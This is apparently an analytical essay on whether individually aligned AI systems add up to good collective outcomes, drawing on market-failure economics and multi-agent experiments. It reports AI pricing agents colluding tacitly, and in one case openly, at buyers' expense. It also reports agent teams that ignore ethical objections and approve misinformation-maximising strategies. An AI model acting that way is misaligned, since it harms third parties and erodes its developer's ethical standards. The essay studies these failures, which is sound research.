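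Even with a faithful adviser, each of Critch's boards faces a hard choice. The adviser can tell its board that all the companies would be better off if every one of them kept its meetings. But until the others agree to do so and the board can check that they are complying, the adviser may also have to say that the company will fall behind if it keeps its own.

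## When aligned parts make an aligned whole: the comparison with market failure

The problem of Critch's boards is one of composition, meaning whether a property of each part carries over to the whole. If every AI system serves its own principal well, under what conditions is everyone well served?

Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, warn that working alongside other agents may pull an AI system away from human values or from what its user wants. They propose a broader standard, "holistic alignment", which an agent meets only if it completes its task with the others, respects the range of users' preferences and values, and ensures humanity's well-being. But this definition of an aligned agent already includes a good collective outcome, so it doesn't help much in working out when ordinary intent alignment would be enough. Economists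 have studied a very similar question about people for more than a century.

### One hundred users

Suppose 100 people each have an AI system, and each system can take an action that benefits its own user by 3 but does 5 units of harm, spread evenly over all 100 users. Each action then harms every user by 0.05. Because acting makes a system's own user better off by 3 − 0.05 = 2.95, every intent-aligned system acts. The 100 actions together harm each user by 5, so everyone ends up at 3 − 5 = −2, compared with 0 if no system had acted.

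Better foresight doesn't help, because acting leaves a user 2.95 better off however many other systems act. An honest system that saw the whole problem coming would still advise its user to go ahead. A user who holds back alone ends at −4.95, while the other 99 end at −1.95. The harm is diffuse because stopping any one action changes each other user's result by only 0.05.

Now let the benefit be *b*, the total cost *c* and the number of users *n*. Acting pays for a single user if *b* is more than *c*/*n*, and it is bad for everyone if they all do it and *b* is less than *c*. So the conflict exists when

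*c*/*n* < *b* < *c*

With one user there is no such range. That user bears the whole cost, so a faithful system would not take the action. If *c* is 5, the range runs from 2.5 to 5 for two users and from 0.05 to 5 for a hundred. Having fewer users narrows the range, but two users with a benefit of 3 each would still both act and both end at −2.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) find the same structure in a model of automation. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves money, but the worker then has less to spend, and all *N* firms in the sector share the lost sales. If every task is equally easy to automate, a firm does best by automating everything once the saving per task exceeds 1/*N* of the lost sales. The firms as a group gain only if the saving exceeds all of the lost sales.

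If some tasks are harder to automate than others, firms automate too many tasks, though not necessarily all of them. Suppose AI does a task for 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost pay. In a market with very many firms, each would then automate twice as much as would maximize the firms' combined profits. These numbers are illustrative, and the excess automation depends on laid-off workers ending up poorer. If they moved into better-paid jobs, competing firms would automate too little.

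### When self-interest does add up

There is a famous case in which composition works. According to the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, a competitive market in equilibrium is Pareto efficient, which means that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The 100 users fail this test, since all of them would gain if they all stopped. The theorem depends on several conditions:

- There are no externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on people who had no say in it.
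- There is a market for everything that matters to people.
- Nobody is powerful enough to set prices.
- Buyers and sellers have adequate information about what they are trading.

To prove this, suppose some other arrangement would be better for Ann and no worse for anyone else. Ann's part of it must cost more than she can afford at current prices, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's part must cost at least as much as what they have now, assuming that people always want a little more of something. The new arrangement would therefore cost more in total than everything the economy can supply, so it is impossible.

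If Ann is one of the 100 users, this argument fails at the first step. She would be better off if the other 99 systems didn't act, and she might well be able to afford to pay for that, but there is no market where she can buy it.

The theorem is useful for AI because it doesn't require anyone to care about anyone else. If intent-aligned systems did all the buying and selling for their principals, and the theorem's conditions held, the result would be efficient. So if such systems cause diffuse harm that leaves everyone worse off, at least one condition has failed, and it may be possible to find out which.

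### Which condition fails?

The flood of job applications involves an externality. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI makes it easy to apply with a customised cover letter, and that the extra applications make screening more expensive for employers and the right candidate harder to pick. The applicants who cause this congestion don't pay for it. Employers also lose information, so a second condition fails.

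*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that looks more like a missing market. On a Friday evening in 2027, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get dinner even though fully booked restaurants have empty tables. If holding a table were expensive, the reservation systems would hold fewer.

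Trivedi and colleagues also describe radiologists who rely on AI to read scans. Junior doctors learn from the AI's annotations, senior doctors get out of practice, and fewer people are left who can catch the AI's mistakes. All hospitals would benefit from a supply of doctors who can work without AI, but a hospital that pays to keep its own doctors in practice gets only part of that benefit.

The pricing systems that settle on high prices without an agreement violate the condition that nobody can set prices. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites simulations of such pricing and some evidence of it from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing began in 2017.

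Hadfield and Koh also discuss what happens if AI systems that shop for people misjudge what they want. The mistakes distort prices little if each shopper is a small part of the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if many of the systems favour the same marketplace, perhaps because they run on the same model, prices stop reflecting what people want. Procurement has a similar problem. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), firms can use AI to bargain with suppliers too small to be worth a human negotiator's time, which multiplies both the gains and any systematic error.

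The most extreme failure that Hadfield and Koh describe comes from a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart from the others. The fast copiers take over until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This resembles the production web, but it happens because buyers have poor information about the machines.

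Fixing one market failure can make another worse, which economists call the problem of the second best. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a monopolist automates the right amount because it bears all of the resulting lost sales itself. Breaking it up would stop it from setting prices, but the new firms would automate too much.

### Efficient but terrible

Even if every condition held, the outcome could be terrible for some people. An allocation in which one person owns everything is Pareto efficient, because giving anything to the others would leave the owner with less.

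Suppose the cost of each action in the 100-user example falls on 100 bystanders who have no AI systems, instead of on the users. When every system acts, each user ends at 3 and each bystander at −5. If the bystanders have money, each can pay a user 4 to stop, and everybody is better off. If they have nothing to pay with, nobody can help them without making a user worse off, so the outcome in which every system acts is efficient.

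People who own no capital could be in this position if AI took over most paid work. The second welfare theorem offers some hope because, under stricter conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth first and then leaving the rest to markets. But someone has to redistribute the wealth, and those who own the most have little reason to do so voluntarily. Redistribution is also hard to carry out without changing how much people work and invest.

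### Charging for the harm

The standard remedy for an externality, proposed by the economist Arthur Pigou, is to charge people for the harm they do to others. In the original example, each action does 4.95 of harm in total to the other 99 users, so the charge is 4.95. Acting is now worth 3 − 0.05 − 4.95 = −2 to the user, so every intent-aligned system stops, even though nobody has changed the systems. In general the charge is *c*(1 − 1/*n*), which is also the form of the automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive. With the illustrative numbers above and very many firms, that tax would be 35% of the wage for each automated task.

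Any charge above 2.95 would stop the 100 systems, but a charge of 4.95 also leads other users to the right decision. Somebody with an urgent need might get 7 from acting, which is more than the total harm of 5. This user still gains 2 after paying the charge, so they go ahead. Somebody who gets 4 from acting should not act, because the action does more harm than good, but a charge of only 3 wouldn't stop them. Whoever sets the charge needs to know only how much harm the action does, not what it is worth to each user.

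Measuring the harm can be difficult. If the true cost were 2 rather than 5, everyone would gain 1 when all the systems act, and a charge of 4.95 would eliminate that gain. With automation, even the sign of the effect is uncertain, because it depends on what happens to laid-off workers.

Someone also has to identify who acts and make them pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a tax authority could do this for automation with mandatory reporting, payroll records and audits of what firms buy. The tax would work less well if firms could move to a country without it.

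Some popular alternatives don't change the decision. A basic income gives every user the same amount whether or not their system acts, so acting is still better by 2.95. A tax on profits takes only part of that 2.95, so acting is still the better choice. Either policy could make life much better for people who lose out, but in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms would automate just as much as before.

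A small charge of this kind already exists. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites, lets site owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages, and Shahidi and colleagues compare this to Pigou's approach. Charging is easy here because the site owner bears the cost and can see who is causing it. An employer could likewise charge for job applications, but the fee would also deter good candidates who are short of money.

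### Bargaining instead

*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) summarises the economist Ronald Coase's proposal that the people affected can negotiate an efficient solution themselves, without the tax, if property rights are well defined and transaction costs are low.

Ann's action alone gains her 2.95 and costs the other 99 users 4.95 together. If she has a right to act, they can pay her 4 to hold back, and both sides gain. If they have a right to be left alone, she would have to pay them at least 4.95, which is more than the action is worth to her. She holds back in both cases, and the right affects only whether the others pay her.

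But the deal creates a total gain of only 2, or at most about 0.02 for each of the other 99 users. If it costs each of them more than that to find Ann, agree on a price and check that she keeps her word, there will be no deal. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) lists further conditions: the parties must know each other's payoffs, act rationally, and not behave differently just because they already hold the right.

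AI agents could greatly reduce the costs of bargaining. Shahidi and colleagues expect them to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" such costs.

The most ambitious version is Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has a personal AI advocate. If a family's child has asthma, their advocate could set a price for diesel trucks to use the family's street, and a truck's agent would pay it or choose another route. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a price.

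Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that bargaining between firms would fail even if it cost nothing. Each firm would gain by breaking an agreement, and its rivals can't easily see how much it has automated. Layoffs are hard to undo, so punishing a firm afterwards doesn't repair the damage. There are also too many firms, and each does too little of the harm to be worth negotiating with.

The 100 users have a similar problem. Suppose some of them agree to hold back while the rest carry on. Members benefit only if at least 61 users join. With exactly 61, each member gains 0.05 and each of the 39 outsiders gains 3.05, so everybody would rather be an outsider. An enforceable contract that takes effect only if all 100 sign would solve this, but any one user could then refuse to sign unless paid. The other 99 stand to gain 198 in total, so the holdout could demand a large payment.

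Krier proposes a way to deal with holdouts. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner could privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn these numbers into a single offer. He thinks owners would do best to be honest, since everyone gets the same price and a high number might prevent the deal. But if every owner has to agree, the price must satisfy the most demanding one, who can raise it by exaggerating. Krier also suggests making people regularly pay a percentage of the price they claim. This could work, but it is a tax that somebody has to collect.

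Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents can use contracts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in games where each player gains by acting selfishly but the group does better if everyone cooperates. Each model was told to maximise its own points. Without help, the models achieved about 7% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with about 80% when they could propose payment contracts and vote on them, with the game enforcing the result. None of these games had more than three players.

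Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of identical models cross a board on which a player often needed the other's chips to reach the goal. The models could promise to pay for each other's moves, but about a third of the promised payments were never made. Contracts that made the payments automatically raised the joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's score rose by 68% while the stronger player's did not rise significantly, so deals that helped both remained hard to find. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may bargain better. But enforcement was automatic in both studies, and neither involved close to 100 parties.

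Better bargainers could also make agreement harder. Hadfield and Koh note that you can often gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than you are. AI makes such a negotiator easy to build, and if both sides use one, they may lose deals that would have helped them both. Some of the effort of dealing with people is also useful because, as a reader objected under Krier's essay, it can show what someone really wants or is able to do. A good job application, for example, used to take effort to write, so it could show an applicant's interest or ability.

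Krier keeps a role for the state alongside bargaining. Somebody has to decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and that decision affects who ends up rich. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because the farmer needs cash now. Courts have to enforce the contracts, and the state has to forbid some things outright, such as making a pandemic pathogen, because no price would be acceptable.

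### When AI changes what people want

The comparison with markets is limited because the welfare theorem describes an economy that has already settled, while people, institutions and other AI systems, as Trivedi and colleagues stress, keep adapting to each new system. They may settle into any of several stable patterns, some much worse than others.

A deeper problem is that the theorem takes people's preferences as given. Perrier (2026) points out in *Post-AGI Economies* that AI systems may choose on people's behalf or manipulate the choices they face, and argues that satisfying a preference somebody induced in you isn't as good for you as satisfying one you formed yourself. Advertisers were changing people's preferences long before AI, but an AI system that advises a person every day and does their shopping could have much more influence than an advertisement.

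Perrier shows that a version of the theorem still holds if every effect of AI on people's autonomy, including manipulation, has a price or is fixed by rights and institutions. This condition is hard to meet. Cloudflare can count how often an agent visits a website, but it is much harder to measure how much an AI system has changed somebody's mind, let alone charge for it.

Suppose that the 100 systems keep acting and that, over the years, the harm bothers their users less, so that an action that once seemed to them to do 5 units of harm now seems to do only 2. Each user's net result rises from −2 to +1. What each user wants no longer conflicts with what is good for all of them, and a charge of 4.95 would make everyone worse off by their present standards. By their old standards they are still at −2, and we can't use Pareto efficiency to decide which standards to apply.

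## What experiments with groups of language models show

Economic theory describes when self-interested agents serve everyone well, but language models may not behave like the agents in the theory. Researchers have begun to test groups of these models directly. The results are hard to compare because "aligned" means something different in almost every study. Großmann reviewed several of these studies and points out that none first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

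It also matters whether the agents share a goal. Carichon and colleagues distinguish groups with a common objective from "mixed-motive" groups, in which each agent has its own objective, and from contests that one agent can win only if the others lose. Diffuse harm comes from systems that separate people deploy for their own purposes, so a team working on a single job can't produce it, even if the team behaves badly. But experiments with such a team can show whether a model still behaves well when several copies of it work together.

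### One model against a team of copies

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to a single model and to a team of copies of the same model. They call behaviour aligned if it follows the model developer's published specification, which for Anthropic's Claude models is called the constitution. Each team's shared goal was to do the job well for its client.

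In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy writes a proposal for a client with an ordinary business aim, such as higher profits at a regional bank. Each scenario is based on a real case in which a US federal agency acted against a company. The bank scenario draws on the case of Countrywide Financial, which reached a settlement over discriminatory lending. The team has managers, specialists and interns who email one another. The single model gets a list of the same roles and simulates a discussion among them before it writes. Another language model grades the proposals for business value and, using a rubric adapted from the constitution, for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7.

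The other two tasks involve writing software. One program recommends 50 news articles to attract as many views as possible, using a dataset in which false articles tend to get more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues could run these programs and count the false articles and missed sepsis cases instead of judging the programs' ethics by eye.

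With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than the single model. In the consulting tasks, the teams scored 2.92 points lower on the ethics scale. The single model refused more jobs, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals explain only about a fifth of it.

Human raters also scored the teams lower than the single model. Shen and colleagues asked them to judge what 74 of the proposals would do if carried out, without telling them which came from a team. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams averaged 0.38 and the single model 0.72, compared with 0.42 and 0.85 from the AI grader. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and their scores correlated only moderately with the grader's (about 0.57), so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

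The transcripts suggest two explanations. One is that managers split the work into narrow sub-tasks, and ethical constraints get lost when nobody writes them into a sub-task. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those assigned financial projections or web searches just did their tasks. A single model working alone saw the whole problem and always reasoned explicitly about ethics. In the news task, single models mostly combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, while most teams used the predictions alone.

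The other explanation is that objections had no effect. Colleagues ignored consultants who raised ethical concerns by email, then stopped writing to them. A team can work around a member that refuses, whereas a single model's refusal ends the job. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suspect that a reviewer can make things worse, because each agent may assume that ethics is someone else's responsibility. These explanations rest on reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the gap itself. But adding reviews alone did not close the gap, and neither the size of the team (from 3 to 16 agents) nor its structure made much difference.

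### What a newer model changed

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether the newer model would behave better in every setting, or would specifically reduce the difference between a team and a single model. They fitted this equation to the scores, which they had rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = *β*₁ · team + *β*₂ · newer model + *β*₃ · (team and newer model)

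Here *β*₁ is the effect of using a team with Opus 4.1, and *β*₂ is the effect of switching a single agent to Opus 4.5. The effect of using a team with Opus 4.5 is *β*₁ + *β*₃. For the ethics scores, the results were:

| Task | Team effect, Opus 4.1 | Team effect, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

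The gap between single agents and teams nearly closed in two settings, which is good evidence that a better individual model can sometimes fix a group's behaviour. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved by 0.213, so the teams stayed just as far behind.

The repair also made the consulting teams less effective. Their advantage over single agents on business goals shrank from 0.550 to 0.062, and their own business score fell by 0.575, which is *β*₂ + *β*₃ for that score. The new teams had become much more like single agents in both effectiveness and ethics. Some may have declined the work as a group, and the equation doesn't separate refusals from more careful proposals.

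Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores with or without a team, and teams of GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. Scoring with a rubric based on OpenAI's published specification showed differences in only some of the scenarios. Newer models have since replaced all of these models, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date, but the experiments still show that a model can follow its specification when it works alone and stop following it in a team.

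This is a failure of composition, but one company would run the team and could reorganise it. A manager can add the missing constraint back to every sub-task. In a market, nobody assigns the sub-tasks, so there may be nowhere to add the constraint.

### Who speaks first

A group's decision can also change when its members and their instructions stay the same. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave copies of one model four roles: consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager. The agents assessed 5,760 invented loan applications in sequence, each reading what the earlier agents had written. The experimenters varied only the order of the roles, trying all 24 possibilities.

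With Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), the group approved between 36.4% and 95.4% of the same applications. Approval tended to be lower when the risk manager or the regulator came early. With Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), the range was 71.5% to 93.2%.

In the experiments by Bajaj and colleagues, the spread fell from 59 percentage points to about 22 with the larger model, so the model matters a lot. Their results therefore don't fully support their conclusion that safety depends mainly on the pattern of interaction and that larger models don't correct the problem. They do have a second reason for concern, because the larger agents agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier mistake.

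When the agents judged separately and another agent combined their opinions, the order no longer mattered. But the small model then approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores, which made it useless to a lender. The larger model still approved more good applicants than bad ones.

In this study, an "aligned" agent works within the fixed norms of its role, and the group shares a task. The results show that an applicant could lose a loan because of a design choice unrelated to the application. The study can't establish which order is harmful, because nobody set a correct approval rate in advance.

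### Following the majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups with no common task. They gave each of 50 copies of a model one of two opposing opinions. At every step, they picked one agent at random, showed it what all the others supported and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and no user. "Aligned" here means that the group supports the opinion the model itself favours.

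When a group of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", it always moved towards self-identification. When 45 of the 50 started in favour of biological sex classification, the group ended up favouring that position in almost every run. Groups running the same model always returned to supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels, however few agents supported it at first.

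A simple formula describes this behaviour. Let *m* be the share of agents holding opinion A minus the share holding opinion B, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent chooses A is

*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

where *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority and *h* measures how much the model favours A. Suppose that *β* is 2 and only 10% of the agents hold A, so that *m* is −0.8. If the model favours A weakly, with *h* = 0.1, an agent chooses A about 6% of the time. This is less than 10%, so A loses even more support. If *h* is 0.5, an agent chooses A about 23% of the time, and the group gradually returns to A. In general, a majority against the model's own preference can persist when *β* is greater than 1 and *h* is below a threshold:

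√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

For *β* = 2 the threshold is about 0.27.

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where the wrong majority could persist, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5-mini. Adding agents that never change their opinion can also produce the wrong majority. On gender and sex, the group kept the opinion of 35 such agents after they had left, but on renewable energy even 225 had no lasting effect.

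This partly resembles diffuse harm, since no single agent can decide the outcome once a majority exists. But some of the pairs were harmless, such as cats and dogs, and this definition counts a group as misaligned if its members prefer cats but it votes for dogs. The experiment also doesn't show that groups drift away from their members' preferences on their own. When the Gemma group started evenly split, it moved toward the option the model favored. Conformity kept a group on the other option after something else had put it there.

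The agents also had no evidence except other agents' opinions, which probably makes conformity look stronger than it would be in a real discussion. In some other experiments, conformity comes partly from the instructions. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found conformity rates of 55–65% in groups of 10 to 40 agents, but the prompt gave the dissenting agents the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in".

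### Two sellers and no agreement

The pricing experiments come closer to diffuse harm, because the agents serve different principals and the harm falls on others. In 2020, before language models could handle pricing, Calvano and colleagues showed that programs using Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method, could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would use them.

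Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language models in much the same market. Two firms sell similar products for 300 rounds, and a separate GPT-4 agent sets each firm's price. Each agent receives both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and is instructed to maximise its user's long-run profit. The instructions don't mention collusion or that its rival is an AI, and the agents can communicate only through their prices.

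Each item costs 1 to make. If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first one sells

*q*₁ = 100 · e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither firm. If each firm ignores future rounds and charges whatever earns it the most given the other's price, both charge 1.47 and earn about 22 per round. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 per round from each.

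When both firms charge high prices, each can earn more by undercutting the other. If one stays at 1.92, the other can lower its price to 1.66 and earn about 41, while the first earns only about 20. Both would therefore cut their prices if the market lasted one round. Over many rounds, a firm may keep its price high because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut.

The GPT-4 agents consistently charged more than 1.47, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while another included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices averaged about 1.69 with the reminder. Without it, they were considerably higher, sometimes above 1.92, and profits were close to a monopolist's. Agents that didn't get the reminder still confirmed the fact when asked, so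 the wording seems to have changed what they focused on.

Fish and colleagues also investigated why the agents set high prices. The agents often wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices than before. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own for several rounds, so they had good reason to be cautious about cutting prices.

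In February 2026 Fish and colleagues reran the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2 and found that the effect persisted after two years of progress in language models. Prices averaged 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and the median was 1.72.

None of these agents disobeyed its principal, and the sellers were better off than under competition. Composition therefore worked for the sellers but failed for the buyers, who had no agent in the market. In the CoopEval games described earlier, language models hardly cooperated without contracts. The pricing agents came much closer to full cooperation, at the expense of the buyers. One likely reason they cooperated more is that they meet repeatedly and can see each other's past behavior.

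Two sellers are too few for the harm to be diffuse, however. Either one could end it by cutting its price.

### More sellers, and different ones

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested groups of up to five sellers. They used agents running an open model based on DeepSeek-R1 and told each one to care about future profits. Two agents settled on a price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price, which repeats the earlier finding. For three, four and five sellers, they report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price, and they conclude that having more sellers breaks up the collusion.

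But these percentages all compare the result with 1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. Extra sellers should push that price down. If customers otherwise follow the same formula, the comparison changes:

| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price for that number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

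Three sellers reached exactly the price that a monopolist owning all three firms would choose. Prices were lower with more sellers, but five sellers still charged well above their competitive level. The five hadn't settled on a common price after 1,000 rounds, and the lowest price any of them charged at the end averaged 1.51 across the runs. The experiment therefore supports the claim that more sellers make high prices harder to sustain, but it doesn't show that five are enough to eliminate them or what would happen with fifty.

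Differences between sellers had a clearer effect. Prices were 10% above the competitive level when one of two agents pursued only immediate profit, and 7% above it when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. A language model and a Q-learning program never settled on a shared high price. A large and a small version of the same model did, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. Keppo and colleagues connect these results to the German petrol stations, where margins rose only if all the local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing.

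How a firm connects the model to its market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, one where the cheaper seller gets all the customers and ordinary learning programs usually end up pricing near cost. Language models that chose a price every round, after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices, could still keep prices high. Models that saw only a summary of their own profits, and periodically chose a set of probabilities for different prices, moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. In mixed markets, one agent sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, while both stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that checking the model and its prompt isn't enough to predict what a pricing agent will do.

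Similar behaviour appears when sellers choose quantities instead of prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between themselves.

Some agents collude more openly. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals in a simulated vending business and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". The agent deliberately sought that result, so the harm came from an agent's goals, as it does in a human cartel.

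### Small groups and short runs

Better training seems more likely to help the consulting teams than the buyers. The teams fell short of a standard that Anthropic had already trained the model to follow, so training it to apply that standard more reliably should improve the teams. But GPT-5.2 was following its instructions when it charged high prices, and those instructions included nothing about buyers. Keppo and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, but a seller who profits from high prices has little reason to add such instructions.

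Composition fails in some of these experiments, but none of them reproduces every feature of a diffuse harm. De Marzo and colleagues used enough agents that no single one mattered, but those agents had no principals and harmed nobody. The pricing agents had principals and raised prices for buyers, but the markets that Fish and Keppo tested never had more than five of them.

Those markets also ran for at most 1,000 rounds, with the same sellers throughout. No new firms entered to undercut them, and no customers organised against them. In a real market, high prices could attract new competitors within weeks. Sellers could also notice which pricing model earns the most and all switch to it, which would remove the differences that kept prices down in Keppo and colleagues' experiments.

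## Whether a group of AI systems can have a goal of its own

If aligning each AI system isn't enough, people could try to align the whole group. But alignment in Christiano's sense depends on what a system is trying to do, so a group can only be aligned in this sense if it can try to do something. People often talk as though groups can, saying that a country wants a port or that the market is looking for cheaper labour. Such remarks can help predict what will happen, but it is harder to say whether the group has a goal. Road traffic is a good first example because there is an exact formula for the goal that a crowd of drivers seems to have.

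### A formula that no driver cares about

Suppose many drivers travel between two towns, and each chooses a long road or a short one. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes an hour if everybody is on it and almost no time if it is nearly empty. The example goes back to Pigou, who in 1920 was probably the first to notice that selfish drivers can waste time this way, according to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017).

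The short road is never slower than the long one, so everybody takes it and travels for an hour. If half the drivers took each road, those on the long road would still need an hour, but the rest would need only half an hour, and the average would fall to 3/4 of an hour. Selfish driving therefore takes 4/3 as long as the best arrangement. The ratio may be lower in real cities, and estimates for Singapore suggest that it is no more than 1.11 to 1.22 there.

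For any split, the average travel time is *x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1, which is lowest when *x* is 1/2. But as Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, shows for road networks in general, drivers behave as if they were jointly minimising a different quantity, called a potential function. Here it is

*x*²/2 + 1 − *x*

This keeps falling as *x* rises from 0 to 1, so it is lowest when everyone is on the short road.

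The formula adds up the travel time each driver would face on joining if the drivers joined the roads one after another. Drivers on the long road face an hour each, for a total of 1 − *x*. On the short road, the first driver faces almost no delay and the last faces *x*, so the average is *x*/2 and the total is *x*²/2. Drivers on the short road actually spend a total of *x*², because each new driver also slows down those already there. The formula leaves out this extra delay, which is the externality.

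When a driver switches to a faster road, the potential falls by exactly the time the driver saves. Drivers stop switching when nobody can save time by doing so, and in networks like this one the potential is then as low as it can go. The formula therefore makes good predictions. If a new motorway cuts the long road to 0.6 hours, the potential becomes *x*²/2 + 0.6(1 − *x*), which is lowest at *x* = 0.6. Drivers also settle there, because both roads then take 0.6 hours.

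However, no driver is trying to minimise this quantity, since each just wants a short trip. Nor is the formula a compromise between the drivers' wishes, as another of Roughgarden's examples shows. Drivers have two routes, each combining a road that takes an hour with a road that takes as many hours as the fraction of drivers on it. They split evenly and travel for an hour and a half. Then a new link, which takes no time to cross, lets drivers use both congestible roads and avoid both hour-long ones. They all do so, and now travel for two hours. The potential has fallen from 1.25 to 1, so the link is an improvement by the crowd's apparent goal, even though it adds half an hour to every driver's trip.

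The same mathematics applies well beyond traffic. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, lists the prisoner's dilemma and price competition among the games in which players' incentives can work "as though they have a common payoff function" despite considerable conflict. The 100 users from the comparison with market failure are another example. Each system gains its own user 2.95 by acting, whatever the others do, so the group seems to maximise 2.95 times the number of systems that act. Its apparent goal is as many actions as possible, although every user would be better off if no system acted than if all of them did.

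Some groups don't have even an apparent goal of this kind. Roughgarden describes a network with two players, one with twice as much traffic to send as the other. Whenever one settles on its best available route, the other wants to switch, so they cycle forever. They can't be jointly minimising anything, because they keep returning to the routes they started with.

### Does it help to assume a goal?

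The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of agency is the easiest for a group to pass. Under his "intentional stance", something is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve an objective. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) applies a version of this test to groups. Under this version, a group is a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a single rational agent with a goal.

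The goal has to help predict behaviour. A stone perfectly maximises any quantity that never changes, but knowing this doesn't help predict what the stone will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore count something as a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour would change in some circumstances.

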